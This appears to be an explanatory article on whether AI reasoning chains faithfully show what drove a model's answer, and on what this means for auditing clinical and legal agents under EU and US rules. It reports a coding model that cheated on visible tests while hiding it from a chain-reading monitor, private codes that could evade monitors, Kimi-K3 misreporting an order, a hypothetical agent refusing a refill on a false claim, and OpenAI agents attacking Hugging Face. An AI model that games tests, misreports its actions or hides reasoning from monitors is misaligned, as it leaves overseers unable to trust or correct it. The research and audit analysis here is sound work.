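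The same study shows that a model that reasons in the open can perform worse than one that doesn't. Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to decide immediately, with no chain of thought, and it scored 0.620. It missed 8% of the moments when it should have spoken, while the untrained model missed 58% even with its reasoning. In an assistant that warns about drug interactions, readable explanations would hardly justify missing that many warnings.

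### Rewarding a chain for what it reveals about the output

Anwar and colleagues reward chains that make the model's output more predictable. For each prompt, the model writes several chains and outputs. The reward compares how probable an output is after its own chain with how probable it is on average after all the chains for that prompt, including its own:

rᵢ = (1 / length of output *i*) × [ln P(output *i* | prompt, chain *i*) − ln(average of P(output *i* | prompt, chain *k*) over all *k*)]

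For example, a model might write four chains about the £50,000 cap and follow one with the single-token output "invalid". If the probability of that token is 0.9 after that chain and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability is 0.9 after all four chains, the reward is zero. The method needs no labels or judge, so there is no particular monitor for the model to exploit.

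The model could still develop a private code in which, for example, a chain that opens with "Let us begin" always leads to "invalid". To discourage this, the training limits how far the model's response to a given chain may move from its initial response. It also caps the reward for chains that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the others.

The researchers applied this training to the GPT-OSS-120B model whose chains they had shortened. On hard science questions, it recovered 56% of the loss in the judge's ratings and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition maths, which the training hadn't included, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

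Another experiment used a coding model that had learned to cheat on visible tests without revealing it. A monitor that read only the chain caught 1.4% of the cheating solutions before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on private codes, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. The training also cut the share of cheating solutions from 86.3% to 26.6%, mostly because the model wrote different chains that led to honest code. This is probably better for users than more candid cheating, but it is not the same as making the original behaviour visible.

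The judge's ratings measure how complete and readable a chain looks. Anwar and colleagues tested the chain's effect more directly by looking for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer. In the shortened model, the share of chains with at least one such passage rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, with widely overlapping error ranges. The evidence that outputs became easier to predict is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the chains had more influence on the final answers.

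A chain that predicts the answer well can still omit the partner's remark if the remark influences the answer through the point about insurance. Anwar and colleagues accept this limit because they aim for monitorability, which they describe as weaker than complete faithfulness.

### Grounded in evidence, but not necessarily faithful

For an agent that searches for documents, a developer can also check the reasoning against what the agent found. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a training method called VERITAS on Search-R1, an agent that alternates between reasoning and web-style searches of Wikipedia. Their reward is

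R = 1.0 × (correct answer) + 0.05 × (reasoning uses the retrieved text) + 0.02 × (answer appears in the last reasoning step)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled examples by whether the reasoning followed from the retrieved text, and a smaller model trained on those labels served as the grader. On 100 examples, this grader agreed with one of the researchers 91% of the time.

The best version used only the rewards for correct answers and for using the retrieved text. It raised average accuracy over seven sets of questions from 43.1% to 44.7%, a small gain that persisted in three repeated runs. It also raised the score for using the text from 0.61 to 0.70. Zhou and colleagues used the same grader in training and testing, so part of that increase may come from the agent learning what that grader scores highly.

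Timing mattered too. The researchers began with the outcome reward alone and phased in the reward for using the text after the first pass through the training data. When they applied it from the start, the score for using the text reached 0.77, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They suggest the early reward kept the agent from exploring different ways to solve the problems.

In a published version of Search-R1, a seemingly harmless reward for correct formatting damaged the agent's reasoning while hardly changing its accuracy. The agent often went from one search to the next without discussing what it had found, and its score for using the text was 0.36.

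VERITAS measures whether reasoning is grounded, meaning that the retrieved evidence supports it. Zhou and colleagues call this faithfulness, but a grounded chain can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The distinction matters even more when such rewards are used in professional fields, as in the medical and bar-exam tasks in *EvidenceRL* (2026). A legal agent might decide that the £50,000 cap is valid because the partner thinks so, then find three judgments that support the conclusion and summarise them accurately. Every sentence would be grounded, but the chain would not mention that the agent had deferred to the partner. Conversely, a chain that openly defers to the partner can be faithful to how the agent reached its answer without being grounded.

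A law firm still has good reason to want grounding, because a lawyer can check a summary against the judgment it cites but has no comparable way to check what influenced the agent. Training for grounding makes the summary more likely to pass that check. It does not show whether the agent would have cited three other judgments for the opposite conclusion if the partner had disagreed.

### Readable chains and useful backtracking

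Training a model to be easy to follow may conflict with training it to recover from dead ends. REMUL reduced phrases such as "wait" and "hold on" from an average of 4.2 to 3.8 per chain, and shortened the chains by about 5% on three of the four sets of problems. A judge model also found the new chains slightly easier to read. Sivakumaran and colleagues present these changes as an improvement and suggest that excessive backtracking may be a sign of unfaithfulness.

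It may equally mean that the problem is hard. Suppose that in the laptop case one rollout goes straight to repair or replacement, while another first tries the short-term right to reject, finds that the 30 days have run out, and then reaches the same remedy. The early cuts in the second chain come while it is still pursuing a refund. If three of the nine listener continuations end with a refund, that rollout scores 6 and the direct one scores 9. GRPO then makes the detour less probable, even though a lawyer would want to know that the model considered a refund and why that option failed.

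If the model no longer needs the failed attempt, leaving it out does no harm. But on a harder problem, the attempt may be how the model finds the solution, and deleting it would make the chain less faithful and less useful. The listener reward on its own lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by about three points. Reduced search could be one reason, though the experiments don't test this. The later fine-tuning more than made up the difference on these problems.

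Anwar and colleagues' training, by contrast, made chains longer. In the version of GPT-OSS-120B that they hadn't shortened, the average chain grew from 71 sentences to as many as 115. This is consistent with Guan and colleagues' finding that longer chains are easier to monitor. An automated monitor can read 115 sentences in seconds, but a doctor between appointments may want only ten. The model could keep its full working for the monitor and write a short account for the doctor, but someone would have to test the faithfulness of that new explanation separately.

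The drop in "wait" and "hold on" is also weak evidence that REMUL reduced real backtracking, since models often write such words without changing course. A better test would put the model at known dead ends before and after training, as Saha and colleagues did with their mazes, and measure whether it had become less likely to turn back.

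## What an auditor can learn from a reasoning trace

An agent is auditable if a third party can later establish what it did, on what evidence, and whether its action was justified. The third party may be a hospital investigating an accident, a regulator, or a lawyer who takes over a file. An auditor may also want to know why the model chose one action over another, and only that question requires a faithful chain of thought. The auditor can answer the other questions from other records, which are usually better evidence.

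| What the auditor asks | Where the answer is | Must the chain be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | A log of its actions | No |
| What evidence did it have? | Saved copies of the documents and search results it opened, and its citations | No |
| Does the conclusion follow? | An independent check of the argument | No |
| Why did the model choose it? | The chain of thought, along with tests that change the input | Yes |

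Software has to write the log because an agent's own account of its actions can be wrong. Kimi-K3, for example, reported a lunch order that it had never placed.

### A refused refill

Suppose the agent in the lisinopril case refuses the renewal without consulting anyone. The patient runs out of tablets, and two weeks later she is in hospital with very high blood pressure. The agent's note reads: "Refused. Patient also takes spironolactone and has had no potassium test since starting it."

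The clinic's investigator starts with the log, which shows that the agent opened the medication list, searched the laboratory results and asked the patient about tests elsewhere, but never ordered a test or passed the request to a doctor. She then compares the files the agent opened with the full record. She finds that the agent did not open a letter from the cardiologist reporting a normal potassium test from three weeks earlier. The patient had forgotten about the test. The agent's note was therefore false, and the investigator can establish this without knowing how the model reasoned.

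Next, a pharmacist considers whether the refusal would have been right if there really had been no test. It would still have been wrong, because a missing test is a reason to order one, and the refusal left the patient without her lisinopril and still taking spironolactone. Software can sometimes help with this kind of check. For example, Med-TIV looks up medical claims, and a formalised statute can be used to calculate deadlines.

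A conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is bad. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model learned school maths from valid worked solutions, but on the hardest problems 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Other models learned from solutions in which a tenth of the tokens in some sentences were out of order. They were nearly as accurate, although none of the reasoning they wrote passed verification. The experiments did not test faithfulness, and a model that writes invalid reasoning may still do useful reasoning internally. But the results show why the pharmacist should assess the refusal itself as well as the argument for it.

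The clinic now knows enough to change its procedures, but the investigator also notices that a receptionist wrote "Always asks early, be firm" in the patient's file. The agent's chain of thought doesn't mention this remark, so either it had no effect or the model left it out. She can test this by running the request many times with and without the remark. If the agent refuses 70% of the time with it and 40% without it, then by Bürger and colleagues' formula at least 43% of the refusals with the remark depended on it. That would be a good reason to keep such remarks away from the agent, though it wouldn't settle what happened in this particular case. The test requires the same model version and inputs, so the clinic has to save the inputs and the supplier has to keep the old model available.

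If the chain had mentioned the remark, she would have had a lead immediately. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading chains even on naturally worded questions, though they were rare. It concludes that chains are better for flagging unreliable outputs than for certifying correct ones. An auditor should follow up any admission in a chain, but shouldn't treat the absence of one as proof that the output is correct.

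### When the user gets only a summary

An auditor may never see the original chain of thought. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the chain and showed users a summary written by a model. By 2025, Anthropic and Google were also providing summaries for their main reasoning models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold the original. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers can store the whole chain.

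If a summary omits the receptionist's remark, the investigator can't tell whether the model never wrote about it or the summariser cut it. Without the full chain, she also can't delete or alter a step to see whether the answer changes. She can still run the request with and without the remark, because that test needs only the inputs and the decisions.

Even the original reasoning trace may need interpretation. In a report on misaligned behaviour, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside extracts from its agents' chains of thought. Davies and Bearman presume that the extracts were too hard to read on their own.

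Developers shared raw chains of thought with METR, an outside evaluator, for a pilot assessment of the risks from their models, and Google DeepMind says it may provide them for specific safety assessments. These arrangements are for evaluating a model in general. A clinic that wants the chain behind one refused prescription would probably have to negotiate access in its contract, along with how long the supplier keeps the chain and who may read it after an accident.

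### Whether readers notice what is wrong

A complete chain helps only if its reader notices the problems. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 online workers. Each saw one image with a short moral scenario, a chain of thought and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the dataset's label. The researchers took sound chains written by GPT-4V and removed a premise, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Each worker was asked whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

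| Chain of thought | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were the hardest errors to spot. When a chain was sound, 15.5% of readers still reported an error, and leaving something out raised that rate by only 24 percentage points. Language models given the same task also missed omissions far more often than other errors, which makes the review harder to automate.

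An omission would be even harder to detect in the refill case. In the experiment, an omission left a gap in the argument, but a chain that leaves out the receptionist's remark can still contain a complete argument about potassium, so even a careful reader would see no gap.

Confident wording, such as "clearly" and "without doubt", lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. It had no measurable effect on agreement or trust.

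Park and colleagues found that readers' trust in a model was closely related to their agreement with its verdict, with a correlation of 0.82. They conclude that readers often trust a model because they agree with its verdict, regardless of flaws in its reasoning. "Regardless" is too strong, because contradictions and invented details clearly lowered both ratings. The experiment also had no group that saw the verdict without a chain, so it can't show whether reading a chain makes people more or less likely to accept a wrong answer.

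These were lay readers judging moral questions. A pharmacist would know more about potassium than those readers knew about the scenarios, but might have less time.

Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) had to diagnose errors in long reasoning chains, which they described as repetitive and poorly structured. Self-corrections and changes of direction made it hard to connect premises with conclusions, so the backtracking that helps a model recover from a dead end can make its reasoning harder to audit. Participants often checked a step by searching the web or comparing it with what they already knew, and these checks are useful whether or not the chain is faithful.

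### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's main duties on logging, transparency and oversight apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gives delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision as reasons. The duties would generally not apply to a law firm's memo-writing agent, because the Annex III entry on justice covers systems for courts and bodies that resolve disputes.

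Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. A chain of thought cannot replace this log, even if it is faithful.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or weak oversight. Such a log might show that a doctor clicked "approve" but not whether she had noticed that a test was missing.

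The European Commission's *Article 13*, on transparency, requires that the organisation using a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and that the supplier's instructions describe the system's limitations. The Commission's *Article 14* adds that the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

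Neither article mentions faithfulness, so a plausible but unfaithful chain might pass a superficial inspection, even though it would make the output harder to interpret correctly. A supplier that knows its model's chains often omit important influences arguably has to list this among the limitations. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and so doesn't adequately address the design and context that lead people to rely too much on AI. A warning in the manual will probably do little to keep a doctor with forty refills to approve before lunch from relying too much on the model.

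The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the person affected by a decision the right to an explanation. The right covers decisions involving most Annex III systems if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

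Suppose a health insurer's model raises a woman's premium mainly because of her postcode, but its chain of thought cites her blood pressure. If the insurer passes on that explanation, she will understand it easily but waste her appeal arguing about her blood pressure. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) maintains that explanations of such decisions must enable people to challenge them effectively. The insurer's explanation would fail that standard, though Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not specify how an insurer must establish the main elements of a decision.

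It is also unclear when people can first use this right. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones only part of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed part includes the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027.

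### What American guidance asks of doctors and lawyers

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical advice software as a medical device. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains which software is exempt. One of the four conditions for exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that suppliers describe the required inputs, the general method and the validation studies in plain language, and that the software flag missing or unexpected patient data. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition, because the clinician would have too little time for the review.

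An unfaithful chain could still give a doctor much of what she needs. If it states the patient's facts accurately and cites the right guideline, she can judge the recommendation on those grounds, whatever influenced the model. But the guidance also calls for identifying the inputs used to generate a recommendation, and a chain that leaves out the receptionist's remark omits one of them. Nor can any chain replace the validation studies. The agent that refused the refill would not have qualified for the exemption anyway, because the exemption excludes software intended to replace a clinician's judgment.

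The main guidance for American lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. Its central warning, as quoted by the legal AI vendor Vaquill, is that relying on a tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification "could violate the duty to provide competent representation". How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. According to the law firm Joseph Hollander's summary, a lawyer may need to check less when using a tool built for legal work, particularly after good experience with it. That seems reasonable if the tool stays the same, but a supplier can change the model behind it, and the lawyer's experience may then no longer apply.

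Reading the chain doesn't independently verify the answer, because the same model wrote both. If the model invents a judgment and cites it in a memo, a faithful chain might help explain how that happened, but the lawyer has to search for the judgment to discover that it doesn't exist.

Vendors market their products with this duty in mind. In *The Next Phase of Professional AI Is Here*, Hron (2026), chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, promises that the company's legal assistant produces work that lawyers can cite, audit and defend, with reasoning traceable enough to verify. A lawyer can test much of that by opening the sources, but she can't use them to test whether the reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer.

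### A proposal to publish the measurements

Measuring how faithful a model's chains are usually requires the raw text, which a clinic or law firm often won't have. Davies and Bearman, whose proposal the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in November 2026, want developers to disclose five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can examine raw chains and relevant details of the model's architecture
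- how readable the chains are, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how the model does on a set of faithfulness tests, before and after post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning
- what share of harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses
- how much better a monitor does with the chain than with the actions alone.

The faithfulness tests would include planted hints, edits to the chain, and paraphrasing. In a paraphrasing test, the experimenter rewords the chain without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording may have carried information that a human reader couldn't see.

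They chose these measures from 21 candidates by scoring each on criteria such as how informative it is and how easily an outsider could verify it. An earlier version had two authors, one of whom assigned the scores while the other reviewed them. They also consulted about ten researchers, but the choice still depends heavily on their judgment.

Davies and Bearman then examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish. Each of the five measures appears in at least one developer's reports, but no developer covers them all, and none publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. The developers also use different methods, so a hospital can't use their figures to compare models.

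One argument for disclosing monitorability figures is that a developer would then risk its reputation by letting monitorability decline. GPT-6 Astra weakens that argument. OpenAI reported that the model was less monitorable than earlier ones and better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. The disclosure drew a lot of criticism, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that reputational pressure may not be enough. Their other argument, that outsiders need the figures to follow the trend, doesn't depend on that pressure.

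The most useful of these figures for a hospital or law firm would be the faithfulness results from before and after post-training, especially if the tests included medical and legal work. The monitoring measures mainly cover harmful behaviour, such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the attack if it had been running. A model could do well on the monitoring measures and still leave the receptionist's remark out of its reasoning.
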